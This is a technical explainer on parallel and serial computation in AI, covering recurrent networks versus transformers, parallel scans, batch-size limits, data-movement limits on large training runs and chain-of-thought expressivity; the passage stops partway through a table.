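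DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combines a symbolic engine with a language model to solve olympiad geometry problems. The engine derives everything it can from the given figure. If that isn't enough, the language model suggests adding a point or line, and the engine tries again. The engine solved 14 of 30 test problems alone and 25 with the language model's help. The full system explored up to 512 approaches at once, but it still solved 21 problems when limited to 8, a 64-fold reduction.

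Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proposes proof steps in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of its solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

In SAT solving, *TurboSAT* (2025) applies the same division of labour without a trained network. A GPU lets variables take values between true and false and gradually improves candidate solutions, then a conventional solver on a CPU completes the most promising ones. The relaxed search can help find a solution, but only the conventional solver can prove that none exists.

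Systems that pair a proposer with a checker keep improving as long as the proposer does most of the computation and each check is short. They need formally stated problems, which include much of mathematics and parts of programming but little else that skilled people do. Checking can also become the bottleneck. Lean can check a thousand short proofs in parallel on a thousand cores, but if testing one idea requires a long simulation or a hard SAT problem, the next proposal that depends on the result has to wait.

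## Why did neural networks gain from parallel hardware, and why did recurrent ones fall behind?

A neural network, such as the one that evaluates positions in AlphaZero, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. During training, a program runs the network on examples and repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the network's errors.

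### A layer as a matrix product

Units in the same layer don't depend on each other's results, so a machine can compute them all at once. For example, a layer of 11,008 units with 4,096 inputs each, processing 192 examples together, requires about 2.1 million separate sums of 4,096 products each. With enough processors, all 8.7 billion multiplications can run in one step, and adding the products in pairs takes twelve more. The layer's roughly 17 billion operations therefore take 13 sequential steps.

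Mathematicians call this calculation a matrix product. Memory latency hardly affects it, and the program uses each weight it fetches for all 192 examples. The layers must run in order, because each takes the previous layer's output as its input, but few networks have more than a couple of hundred layers. Training adds a pass through the layers in reverse order to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and this pass also consists of matrix products.

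### From two cores to a graphics card

Deep belief networks, an early type of multilayer network, took days or weeks to train on a desktop computer. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) moved the training to a graphics card, citing the stalled clock rates of ordinary processors as one reason. They compared the card, which had 240 small cores, with a dual-core processor running well-optimised matrix software. The times below are for training one layer on a million examples.

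| Inputs × units | Weights | Two processor cores | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The speed-up grew with layer size because larger matrices kept more cores busy, so Gustafson's reply to Amdahl applies. Raina and colleagues reported that the deep belief networks they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. On the graphics card, they could train one with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. When they divided a network into many small patches, each with its own small matrix, the speed-up fell to about tenfold.

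Training is also partly serial, because each weight update starts from the result of the previous one. Raina and colleagues therefore split up the arithmetic within each update and ran the updates in sequence. How far developers can reduce the number of updates is a separate problem, and it limits how many machines a training run can use.

In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Its builders at the University of Toronto trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards sold for video games. The cards' memory limited the network's size, and its builders expected better results simply from waiting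 for faster cards and larger datasets.

Neural networks have gained from almost every increase in parallel throughput. Feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers once without looping back, are still gaining.

### Reading a text in order or all at once

A recurrent network handles text, speech and other sequences by keeping a memory, the hidden state, and updating it with every new item. If *h*ₗ is the state after item *l* and *x*ₗ is the item itself, the rule is

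*h*ₗ = *f*(*h*ₗ₋₁, *x*ₗ),

where training determines the details of *f*. The best-known version, long short-term memory (LSTM), dates from 1997. It has gates that control how much of the old state to keep. A later and simpler version is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Until about 2017, most leading systems for translation and speech recognition used networks of this kind.

A recurrent network must compute *h*ₗ₋₁ before it can compute *h*ₗ. Suppose a network with 32 layers trains on a text of 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A higher layer can process the first token while the layer below processes the second, but the longest chain of steps that must run in order is still about 2,080 steps long. Processing many texts at once can keep the processors busy, but larger batches shorten training only up to a point, and they don't shorten the chain within each text.

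The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no such chain. It uses attention, which means that for each position in the text, the network computes how relevant every earlier position is and takes an average weighted by relevance. During training the whole text is already known, so the machine can do this for all positions at once, with later words masked so that the network can't use them to make its predictions. A trained transformer has to proceed token by token only when it writes new text.

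Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues compared the two kinds of layer in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. They used *n* for the length of the text and *d* for the number of values that represent each token.

| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | proportional to *n*² × *d* | proportional to *n* × *d*² |
| Dependent steps | constant | proportional to *n* |
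| Steps between the two most distant tokens | constant | proportional to *n* |

The comparison treats a matrix product as one step. Counting additions in pairs would make the number of sequential steps grow roughly with the logarithm of *n* instead of staying constant, but that logarithm is only 11 for 2,048 tokens. With *d* at 4,096, attention over 2,048 tokens takes roughly half as many operations as the recurrent layer, so the transformer has a shorter critical path without extra work. At 16,384 tokens, attention takes roughly four times as many operations as the recurrent layer.

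### How much of the lead came from parallel training?

The last row of the table suggests that transformers may also learn better. Information from the first word of a long text can directly affect a transformer's last prediction, while in a recurrent network it has to be preserved through thousands of updates first.

One way to separate this advantage from faster training is to compare the two by number of operations instead of running time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that an LSTM language model needed 7.9 times as many operations as a modern transformer to reach a fairly modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as many to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated it at 60, and Sanderson and colleagues at 20 to 50.

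These factors leave out parallelism, so the transformer would probably have beaten the LSTM even on a machine with a single, extremely fast processor. Part of the gap may exist because researchers spent years refining transformers while doing little work on LSTMs. That probably doesn't explain why the gap widens with scale, because the same study found that the difference between an older and a modern transformer stays about the same at every scale.

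Newer recurrent designs come much closer to transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that largely trains in parallel. As texts get longer, attention takes up a growing share of a transformer's computation, and the best transformer size for a given amount of computation shrinks. The best xLSTM size hardly changes, because xLSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

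*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer with a recurrent component to an ordinary one with twice as many layers. At roughly equal computation, the recurrent model trained on half as much text. Its predictions were worse by 0.014 bits per byte at the smallest budget and by 0.001 at the largest, where both models scored about 0.72. So the classic LSTM's large deficit doesn't seem inherent to recurrence. Transformers' faster training may have contributed to that deficit indirectly, since researchers who can finish more experiments improve their designs sooner.

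### Combining the steps of a linear recurrence

Many of the newer designs avoid the serial chain by making the update linear, which means that the new state is a multiple of the old one plus something that depends on the input:

*h*ₗ = *a*ₗ × *h*ₗ₋₁ + *b*ₗ.

Two such steps in a row make another step of the same form. If one step doubles the state and adds 3, and the next multiplies it by 5 and adds 1, the two together multiply it by 10 and add 16. In general,

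*h*₂ = *a*₂ × (*a*₁ × *h*₀ + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁) × *h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂).

The machine can compute the combined step without knowing *h*₀. In the first round, it merges each step with the one before it. In the second, it merges each result with the one two places back, and in the third, with the one four places back. After these three rounds, every position in a sequence of eight steps has the combined effect of all the steps up to it, and the machine can compute all eight states at once. A sequence of *n* steps needs about log₂ *n* rounds, so 2,048 steps take 11.

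Computer scientists call this method a parallel scan. It works like adding a billion numbers in pairs, but it also produces all the intermediate results. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, and Guy Steele described it in 1986 among the algorithms suited to such computers. Their simple version takes about *n* × log₂ *n* merges, which is more total work than a serial loop does, but later versions need only a small multiple of *n*.

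Mamba, the best-known language model of this type, has a linear recurrence and trains with a parallel scan, which merges updates from different time steps. The linear recurrence limits what one layer can compute, but nonlinear updates don't merge in this way. Combining two of them usually produces an update more complicated than either, and the description keeps growing with every merge.

### Solving a nonlinear recurrence all at once

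*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) extends the parallel scan to nonlinear networks. It treats the states as *L* unknowns in a system of *L* equations, one for each position in the text, and solves the system with Newton's method. This method starts from a guess, replaces each curved function with its tangent at that point, solves the resulting linear problem and uses the solution as the next guess.

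The initial guess for each state is what the update would give if the previous state were zero, which the machine can compute for all positions at once. It then calculates two things at every position. One is the error *r*ₗ, the difference between *f*(*h*ₗ₋₁, *x*ₗ) and the current guess for *h*ₗ. The other is the slope *J*ₗ, which measures how strongly a change in the previous state would affect this one. The correction *δ*ₗ to each guess then has to satisfy

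*δ*ₗ = *J*ₗ × *δ*ₗ₋₁ + *r*ₗ.

This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan solves it in about log₂ *L* rounds. The machine adds the corrections to the guesses and repeats the procedure.

In the worst case, Newton's method needs *L* iterations, one for each position, which would make it slower than processing the text in order. For the networks that Danieli and colleagues tested, three iterations were enough, both at the start and at the end of training. For 2,048 tokens, that means about 33 rounds of merging instead of 2,048 dependent steps. The reverse pass is already linear, so it takes a single scan. The method ran up to 665 times faster than a plain sequential version.

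Danieli and colleagues used it to train adapted versions of the GRU and the LSTM with up to 7 billion parameters, alongside a transformer and Mamba2, the successor to Mamba. The table shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each prediction, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
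| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

As the models grow, the recurrent networks go from behind the transformer to slightly ahead, whereas the classic LSTM fell further behind. The difference may come from the rest of the network, since Danieli and colleagues kept the overall structure of a transformer, replaced attention with a recurrent cell and added some parts from Mamba. Their transformer may also have been a weak baseline, because they tried only a few training settings for each model and the transformer's error fell less smoothly than the recurrent networks' did. The texts were also short by current standards, at 2,048 tokens, and attention's direct access to distant words matters more in longer ones. At the largest size, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613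 for the GRU and 715 for the LSTM.

These results are for restricted forms of recurrence. In an ordinary LSTM, every value in the hidden state can influence every other at the next step. With a state of 1,000 values, the slope *J*ₗ would be a table of a million numbers for each token, and merging two such tables would take a billion multiplications. Danieli and colleagues therefore let each value depend only on its own past, apart from a two-way link between the LSTM's two kinds of memory. The layers that follow mix the values.

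Newton's method also has to converge quickly, which is not guaranteed for a new design. Danieli and colleagues cite work linking fast convergence to stability, which means that small disturbances die out over time. If disturbances grow instead, the method would probably need many more iterations. In the language models, a cap on the weights that carry the state forward kept the slopes small.

That cap matters for the main argument for nonlinear recurrence. In a parity test, a model must tell whether a row of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Single-layer versions of the GRU and LSTM scored 100%, but only after Danieli and colleagues removed the cap. The transformer and Mamba2 did little better than guessing. Linearity is not the only reason Mamba2 failed. A linear recurrence could track parity by multiplying its state by −1 each time it reads a 1, but Mamba restricts the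 multipliers to values between 0 and 1. In ordinary language modelling, Mamba2 did best at every model size, so the nonlinear update brought no visible benefit there.

Recurrent networks can gain from parallel hardware if they are reformulated to use either a linear update or a nonlinear one whose states Newton's method can compute in parallel. Both changes restrict how the network can update its state.

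### A case for slow training

*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) argues that this freedom is worth keeping. Keiblinger calls a network recurrence-complete if it can carry out any update that depends on earlier states, however complicated. The paper proves that no such network can always avoid a chain of sequential steps as long as the sequence. The proof treats the update as a black box, so the only way to get the next state is to feed in the current one.

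This doesn't contradict ParaRNN, which computes the update's slopes instead of treating the update as a black box, and which can still need as many iterations as there are positions. The two results leave open how often useful tasks require an update that such shortcuts don't speed up. Keiblinger's main candidate for such a task is a software agent's long session, in which commands have side effects that never appear on the screen. To know the current state of the files, the agent would have to track every change in order.

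Small experiments partly support the argument. Keiblinger trained networks to predict the endings of short computer programs made of up to 16 blocks, where each block determines which one runs next. An LSTM with one layer predicted 94.7% of the endings correctly, against 87.9% for a Mamba model with 16 layers. Transformers did badly even on programs of up to four blocks, where the best, with six layers, reached 82%. It had more layers than the programs had blocks and scored over 99% on its training examples, so it seems to have failed because it memorised them, not because it lacked serial depth.

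The full-scale model combines both kinds of network, using a transformer to read each frame (a picture of a text terminal with 7,680 characters) and an LSTM to carry information from one frame to the next. Keiblinger turned the edit histories of public software projects into imitation typing sessions and trained the model to predict the next keystrokes. For a model with 82 million parameters trained for 4,000 steps, the prediction error (training loss) was 4.69 with sequences of 2 frames, 1.01 with 128 frames and 0.61 with 1,024. Longer sequences take proportionally longer to process, but in Keiblinger's runs they eventually produced a lower error than shorter ones even for the same training time.

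It is less clear that the serial part caused the gains. When Keiblinger replaced the LSTM with attention and used a smaller dataset, progress levelled off earlier, but longer sequences still helped in much the same way. Keiblinger also reports no behaviour so far that distinguishes the model from ordinary language models, and expects that any ability to plan ahead would require sequences of at least 100,000 frames.

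At 1,024 frames, one training step took 20 minutes. If the time keeps growing in proportion, a step with 100,000 frames would take about 33 hours, and 4,000 steps about 15 years. Most of this time probably goes into reading the frames rather than into the recurrence. Twenty minutes is more than a second per frame, far longer than a small LSTM needs for one update, and Keiblinger estimates that linking the frames takes only about 7% of the operations, while reading them takes the rest. Each frame can be read independently, but the training program works backwards through them one at a time to save memory. A machine with far more processors and memory could read them in parallel. If an LSTM update took a tenth of a millisecond, the remaining chain of 100,000 updates, run forwards and backwards, would take about 20 seconds per training step.

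## How far can one training run be spread over more processors?

In transformer training, weight updates must be computed one after another, and so must the layers within each update. A 100-layer network trained for a million updates must therefore do about 200 million layer computations in sequence, counting one forward and one backward pass per update. Extra processors have to divide the examples within an update and the units within a layer.

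### Dividing one update

Data parallelism splits the batch, the group of examples that the program uses for one update, across processors. Each processor holds a copy of the network and calculates from its own examples how the weights should change. The processors then average their results. The averaging involves every weight but happens only once per update.

Tensor parallelism splits the width of a layer. Each processor stores one block of the layer's weight matrix and computes its part of the matrix product. The processors have to combine these parts in every layer, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a small group of chips that share very fast links.

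Pipeline parallelism splits the depth of the network. Each processor handles a few neighbouring layers, and the batch moves through the processors in small portions. Every portion still passes through all the layers in order, so the pipeline raises throughput without shortening the chain. Processors also sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. In a simple schedule with *P* stages and *m* portions, the idle share of the time is

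(*P* − 1) / (*P* − 1 + *m*),

so eight stages waste 47% of their time with 8 portions and 10% with 64. Newer schedules avoid these gaps by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but they need about twice as many portions as stages.

Expert parallelism works only in sparse networks, also called mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a network contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Different processors store different experts, so tokens travel between processors to reach the experts picked for them.

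Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, argue that there are only four methods. A program can divide a single matrix product only along the batch or along the width of the layer. Otherwise, it must give processors different matrix products, which belong either to different layers or to different experts. (They treat splitting one long text among processors as a form of data parallelism.) Data and pipeline parallelism both split the batch, so batch size largely determines how many processors can work on an update.

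### Why a larger batch eventually stops helping

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how a small change in its weight would change the network's error. Ideally the program would use the true slopes, which are averages over all possible examples, but it can only estimate them by averaging over a batch. Let *G*² be the sum of the squares of the true slopes, and let *S* be the total variance of the slopes across examples. Averaging over *B* examples cuts the variance to *S*/*B*, so the squares of the estimated slopes add up to *G*² + *S*/*B* on average.

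Suppose the program changes the weights by *ε* times the estimated gradient, and the error curves equally strongly in every direction, with curvature *h*. The expected fall in error is then

*ε* × *G*² − ½ × *h* × *ε*² × (*G*² + *S*/*B*).

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is what the curvature takes back, and noise makes it larger. With the best choice of *ε*, the expression becomes

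fall in error = maximum / (1 + (*S*/*G*²) / *B*),

where the maximum, *G*²/2*h*, is what a noiseless gradient would achieve. The ratio *S*/*G*² is known as the noise scale. If it equals 1 million tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens achieves 9% of the maximum, a batch of 1 million achieves 50%, and a batch of 10 million achieves 91%. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens takes ten times the computation for 1.8 times the progress.

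In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), researchers at OpenAI proposed the noise scale as an estimate of the critical batch size. If *K* is the number of updates needed to reach a given error and *D* the number of examples, their trade-off is

(*K*/*K*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*D*/*D*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1.

Here *K*ₘᵢₙ is the number of updates a run needs with an unlimited batch, and *D*ₘᵢₙ is the number of examples it needs with very small batches. At the critical batch size, *D*ₘᵢₙ/*K*ₘᵢₙ, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. Getting within 10% of the fewest possible updates takes eleven times the minimum number of examples. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) predicted that useful batches would keep growing, because harder tasks tend to have noisier gradients.

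Image recognition showed early on how much time large batches can save. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists record times for training the ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet photographs, which fell from 29 hours in 2015 to 67 seconds in 2019, a speedup of roughly 1,560 times. The batch grew from 256 images to about 65,000 over the same period, which explains a factor of 256. Faster updates explain the remaining factor of about six.

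Yang You and colleagues then tried 819,200 images per update, which leaves only 141 updates in the usual 90 passes through the data. With ordinary settings, the network learned nothing. With the best combination of methods they found, it classified 19% of the test images correctly, against a target of 75.9%. Thousands of additional passes raised this to 71.8% at most. Under the 2018 trade-off, enough extra examples should make up for any batch size, so this failure must have another cause. It may be less of a problem for language models, because they read most of their training text only once or a few times, while the image network saw the same 1.28 million pictures over and over.

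### How fast the useful batch grows

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes two batch sizes. The optimal batch size gives the lowest final error for a fixed amount of data. The critical batch size is usually larger, and is the point beyond which reducing the number of updates requires a lot of extra data. In practice, very small batches do worse with AdamW, the update rule that most developers use, although the 2018 formula implies that a single example per update would always make the best use of data.

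Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which training takes 20% more updates than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of updates. When they increased model size and data together, the critical batch size rose from roughly 0.4 to 1.3 million tokens on their fitted curve. With the amount of data fixed, doubling the model size raised it by only about 6%. Training a model of fixed size on more data did raise it, so the growth seems to come from the data. Deeper and wider networks of the same total size had about the same critical batch size.

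This favours parallel training because larger models are usually trained for longer, but measurements of the critical batch size differ widely. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, question the noise scale because its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, and neither holds in practice. They took saved copies of two OLMo language models from different stages of training and continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that trained the model as well as smaller ones did. Over the course of training, it rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower.

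The curve looked similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Merrill and colleagues used it to plan a run that started with small batches and doubled the batch size twice. The run took 43% fewer updates and ended with a slightly lower error. The levelling off is less certain than this saving, because a test on 2 billion tokens allows only about 120 updates with batches of 16.8 million tokens. They note that a longer test might have given larger values.

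*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also suggests that the critical batch size depends on the training method. With 10.4 billion training tokens, batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens reached the same final error to within 0.001, and even batches of 2 million came within 0.004. According to Zhang and colleagues' curve, batches of 2 million would be too large for so short a run.

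Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the effect of data into two parts. If *N* is the number of weights, *M* the number of tokens per batch and *K* the number of updates, the formula for the final error is

*E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*M*^*β* + *C*/*K*^*γ*,

where training runs determine the constants. Even an infinite batch removes only the third term, and the fourth shrinks only with more updates. For a fixed number of tokens, *D* = *M* × *K*, the formula gives a best batch size proportional to *D*^0.566. Schaipp compares this with rules from Li and colleagues, Bergsma and colleagues and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Applied to 15 trillion tokens, the four rules give:

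| Rule | Best batch grows as | Best batch (tokens) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues, for texts of 4,096 tokens | *D*^0.383 | 14 million | 1.1 million |
| Schaipp | *D*^0.566 | 19 million | 780,000 |
| Li and colleagues | *D*^0.571 | 19 million | 770,000 |
| DeepSeek | *D*^0.688 | 100 million | 150,000 |

These are long extrapolations, because the researchers fitted their rules to much smaller runs. Schaipp's agreement with Li and colleagues is also weak evidence, since both used the same runs. When Schaipp fitted a rule directly to the best batches and left out the longest runs, the exponent dropped from 0.584 to 0.468. The three-term formula was more stable, but on this data it gave an unavoidable error of about zero, which can't be right because nobody can predict text perfectly.

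All four exponents are below 1, so the number of updates still grows with the data. By Schaipp's rule, ten times as much data takes about 2.7 times as many updates. Networks also get deeper as they grow. Across a set of models DeepMind trained in 2022, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the number of layers grew as the number of weights to the power 0.27, so ten times the weights means 1.9 times as many layers. A run with ten times the data and ten times the weights therefore needs a hundred times the work, but its critical path is only about five times longer, so it can use about twenty times as many processors. This is Gustafson's argument again, except that here the serial part grows too.

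### A run of 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens with 16 million tokens per update. Meta used similar numbers for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The run needs about 940,000 updates, which take about 33 days at 3 seconds each. If the machine can't complete an update any faster, adding processors doesn't shorten the run. Doubling the batch to 32 million tokens per update would cut it to about 16 days, but only if each update made twice as much progress.

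Dividing each layer among more processors can sometimes shorten the time each update takes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set out to calculate how far this can go.

### The latency wall

They start with the minimum time a machine needs to compute one matrix product and pass on the result. On an A100, a graphics processor from 2020, even a tiny matrix product took about 4.5 microseconds, because starting the calculation takes a fixed amount of time. Sending the result to other chips takes about as long, so they assume 9 microseconds in total. Their simplified network has 100 blocks with two matrix products each. A forward and a backward pass therefore contain 400 steps that must run one after another, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

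Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such updates. With 4 million tokens per update, the run could process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By DeepMind's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, that much data suits a model with about 440 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the run would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations. Under these assumptions, no larger run would fit into three months, even with unlimited processors.

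The limit on a run's total computation grows with the square of the batch size. Doubling the batch doubles the tokens that the run can process in three months, and these suit a model twice as large, so the total computation quadruples. Halving the number of layers has the same effect because each update then takes half as long. A network with fewer layers can keep its size by being wider, since width offers more room for tensor parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much accuracy a developer would lose by making a network much wider and shallower.

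Current training runs are far from this limit. At 3.6 milliseconds per update, the 940,000 updates in the example would take less than an hour. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical matrix product in the training of Falcon-180B, a large model from 2023, took about a millisecond, around 200 times the minimum they measured.

### Moving data between chips

Processors start to wait for data long before latency becomes the main limit. When a program divides a matrix product into blocks, the arithmetic in each block is proportional to the block's volume, and the data it has to exchange is proportional to its surface area. Halving all three dimensions of a block cuts the multiplications to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Spreading a run over more chips makes the blocks smaller, and eventually the links can't deliver data as fast as the chips could process it.

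Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on several generations of NVIDIA chips, searching for the best combination of the four kinds of parallelism at each size. They count a run as inefficient when its chips achieve less than 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense networks, which use all their weights for every token, runs became inefficient at about 3 × 10²⁸ operations on the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ on its successor, the H100. The H100's limit is slightly lower because its arithmetic improved more than its links. The simulation assumes that no chip fails, so real runs would probably reach the limit at a smaller size.

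They also changed the hardware in the simulation. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection, which in the standard H100 system joins only eight chips.

| H100 system | Efficient up to (operations) |
|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies a tenth as long | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited bandwidth between chips, latencies a tenth as long | 9 × 10³¹ |

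Each improvement alone gives a gain of 5 to 20 times, but the two together give about 2,500 times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think current technology allows little more than a tenfold cut in latency, because the delay between chips would then be only a few times that of a memory access.

Larger batches matter at least as much. In the standard simulation, batch size grows as total computation to the power 1/6. Using DeepSeek's exponent of about 1/3 instead raised the limit on the H100 from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Three later estimates fall between these exponents. If data and model size grow in proportion, the amount of data rises as the square root of computation, so Schaipp's rule gives an exponent of about 0.28 and the rule of Bergsma and colleagues gives about 0.19. The curve of Zhang and colleagues gives about 0.24. If the critical batch size instead levels off at 17 million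 tokens, as the OLMo measurements suggest, even the exponent of 1/6 eventually becomes too optimistic.

### How close the largest runs are

In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the efficiency limit was about a hundred times the size of the largest training run at the time. They expected training to reach it in about three years if computation kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At the same growth rate, the largest run in autumn 2026 would use around 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about a seventh of the limit for the H100. This figure is an extrapolation, and it is hard to check because the leading developers rarely publish the data needed.

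Newer hardware has since raised the limit. NVIDIA's GB200 system, announced in 2024, joins 72 chips by NVLink, up from 8, and each chip does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula, the limit rises with the square of the number of chips in such a group and, if the links between groups stay the same, falls with the square of each chip's speed. The larger group raises the limit by a factor of about 80 and the faster chips lower it by a factor of about 6, so it rises roughly tenfold, to somewhere above 10²⁹ operations.

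Batches have also grown. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with up to 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, or 63 million tokens. V3 is a sparse network, and sparse networks may tolerate larger batches because each expert processes only part of the batch. Together, these changes make data movement unlikely to stop the next few generations of training runs. Cost may stop them sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ operations on H100s would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

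These limits apply to training on existing text. Reinforcement learning with long episodes adds more steps that must run one after another, because the model has to finish acting before it can learn from the outcome.

### Training that communicates rarely

A single site may lack the electricity for a very large run, but links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic between sites. Each site starts with a copy of the same network and trains it on its own data for several hundred updates. The sites then average their changes, apply the average to the shared network with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

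In the original DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of processors exchanged their changes once every 500 updates instead of after each one. The model had 150 million weights and reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism with the same data and the same number of updates. A single group that made eight times as many updates did better still, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

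Zachary Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo in 2025 on models with up to 10 billion weights. They found that its results improved faster with model size than those of ordinary data parallelism, and that it worked best with larger batches. Both findings suggest that DiLoCo might let a run usefully process more tokens at once, as well as easing the bandwidth problem. Another version from Google DeepMind exchanges only part of the weights at a time, while training continues, so the sites need less bandwidth at any one moment.

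The company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. The processors spent about 96% of the time computing when all were in the United States, and 83% when spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly an eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform near the limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated. Each site also has to carry out its updates in order, and DiLoCo does not shorten the time each update takes.

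## Does reasoning still need fast serial steps?

A transformer trains on all positions of a text at once, but it writes new text one token at a time. Many language models now write thousands of tokens of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. A language model therefore depends on serial speed to the extent that good answers need one long chain and machines can't produce tokens faster by other means.

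### What a transformer can compute in one pass

When a model answers immediately after reading a question, the information passes through each layer once, so a network with 100 layers has 100 rounds of computation, whether the question is 50 tokens long or 50,000. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what such a network can do by comparing it with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs true if at least a certain number of them are true.

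A shallow circuit of threshold gates can provably imitate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. The circuit has to get wider for longer texts, but its depth stays the same. Complexity theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

The proof goes through the transformer layer by layer. Attention adds up values from all positions, and threshold gates can add any quantity of numbers at a fixed depth. The other operations work on one position at a time, on numbers with so few digits that a shallow circuit can handle them. The proof's main assumption is this limit on digits, which Merrill and Sabharwal let grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Real models are more restricted, since they use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program assumed unlimited precision.

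Most theorists believe that some problems in polynomial time lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer can solve all of them exactly in one pass. One example is deriving every consequence of rules with two conditions, the propagation problem that also slows down SAT solvers. Another is checking whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence. This limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large network may still handle every case that fits on a page.

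Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism trade-off, in which the property that lets a network train efficiently on many processors also makes its computation shallow. They also mention that the restriction might instead help networks learn by ruling out some solutions, but they have no evidence for this.

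### How a chain of thought adds steps

The limit no longer holds once a model reads its own output, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass through all the layers. A 1,000-token chain of thought lets a 100-layer network do up to 100,000 layer computations in a row.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can, using about *T* intermediate tokens. To evaluate a circuit, for example, the model works through it one gate at a time, as a single processor would. It writes each gate's value as a token, using attention to look up the values of the earlier gates that feed it.

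*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, for an input of *n* tokens, the length of the chain greatly affects what a transformer can compute.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
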